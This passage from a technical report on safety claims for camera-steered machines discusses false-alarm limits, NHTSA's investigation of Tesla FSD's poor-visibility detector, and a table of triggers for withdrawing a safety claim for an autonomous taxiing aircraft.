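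The limit on false alarms applies to each run separately. At 5% per run, an aircraft with 20 runs a day could average one false alarm a day. For a machine that steers by camera, the measure of danger should use a position from another source, because an undetected perception failure can make a dangerous course look safe if the measure uses the camera's estimate.

### Tesla's detector for poor visibility

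An American investigation shows how hard it is for outsiders to check such a system once it is on the road. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers a car using cameras alone while the driver supervises. A "degradation detection system" is meant to recognise when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras and to warn the driver. In this report's terms, the detector is the failure predictor and the driver is the fallback.

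The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal road safety regulator, began a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the engineering analysis, covers about 3.2 million vehicles and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA says that in the crashes it had reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Such late alerts count as misses when bounding undetected failures.

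Tesla began to develop an update to the detector in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In the document that closed the preliminary evaluation, NHTSA notes that Tesla has also said publicly that a new way of processing camera data, "direct photon-counting", eliminates the degradation that glare causes. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026) that Tesla says it has updated the camera hardware and improved the software. The site also reports that in June 2026 Tesla settled the lawsuit over the fatal crash.

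Nobody can calculate a miss rate from the nine crashes, because they leave out cases in which the detector warned the driver in time and cases in which it missed a failure but no crash followed. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes consistently. NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting and is examining six more incidents.

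NHTSA has since asked for better data. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2 July 2026), it requests the numbers of true alarms, false alarms, misses and correct silences for two versions of the detector. It also asks whether changes that reduced false alarms led to more misses, and how long the system takes to warn the driver after the view first becomes obscured. These are the right questions for bounding undetected failures. NHTSA also requests monthly mileage for each driving mode, but it does not ask how many of those miles were in fog or glare. Without that figure, the answers would not give a failure rate per mile in poor visibility.

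An update that changes only the warning can make the complete system less safe, even if perception and the detector work exactly as before, because drivers may notice the alert later or not at all. According to the letter, Tesla made such an update in 2024, when it changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. Engineers would have to measure again how often drivers react in time.

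Most of Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. On 6 August, NHTSA (2026) gave the company until 23 September to answer the question about reducing false alarms. When it granted the extension, the regulator had not announced a conclusion. It must carry out an engineering analysis before it can seek a compulsory recall.

### When to withdraw the claim

A developer can avoid some of these problems by deciding before release which events will suspend or withdraw the claim. Once a failure has happened, it is tempting to explain it away as a special case. For the taxiing aircraft, the list might look like this:

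| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| New network, predictor, camera or cockpit warning, or a higher alarm threshold | No claim for the new version until a joint test supports it |
| A condition missing from the tests, such as snow | A pilot steers |
| Wet runs exceed 40% of the total in any month | A pilot steers in the wet |
| The sequential test reaches 20 | Withdraw the claim and investigate |
| An undetected failure causes harm | Stop automatic taxiing at once |
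| Audited runs without a usable record of the true position | Count them as undetected failures |

The 40% comes from the bounds for each condition. Suppose tests support a bound of 3 undetected failures per 100,000 runs in dry conditions and 8 in wet conditions. The weighted bound is 4 if 20% of runs are wet, and it reaches the limit of 5 if 40% are.

The rule for unusable records is strict because one run in 20,000 with an unknown outcome could use up everything the limit allows. If engineers left such runs out, they might lose the cases they are looking for, because perception and labelling often fail on the same scenes.

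The fewer runs are audited, the longer a problem can go unnoticed. A fleet of 50 aircraft, each making 20 runs a day, makes 1,000 runs daily. If undetected failures become ten times as common as the limit allows, a sequential test would take four to eight days on average to reveal the increase with every run audited, and six to eleven weeks with one run in ten audited. In those six to eleven weeks, the fleet would have roughly 20 to 40 undetected failures.

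The alarm rate can be measured on every run without labels, and a sudden change in it is a good reason for extra audits. A fall in the rate may mean either that perception has improved or that the predictor has stopped detecting perception failures.

After a withdrawal, the engineers can use the failures to repair the system and to check that the new version no longer makes the same mistakes. The count of clean runs for the new bound restarts from zero, and passing this check does not add to it, because the engineers built the new version to pass.
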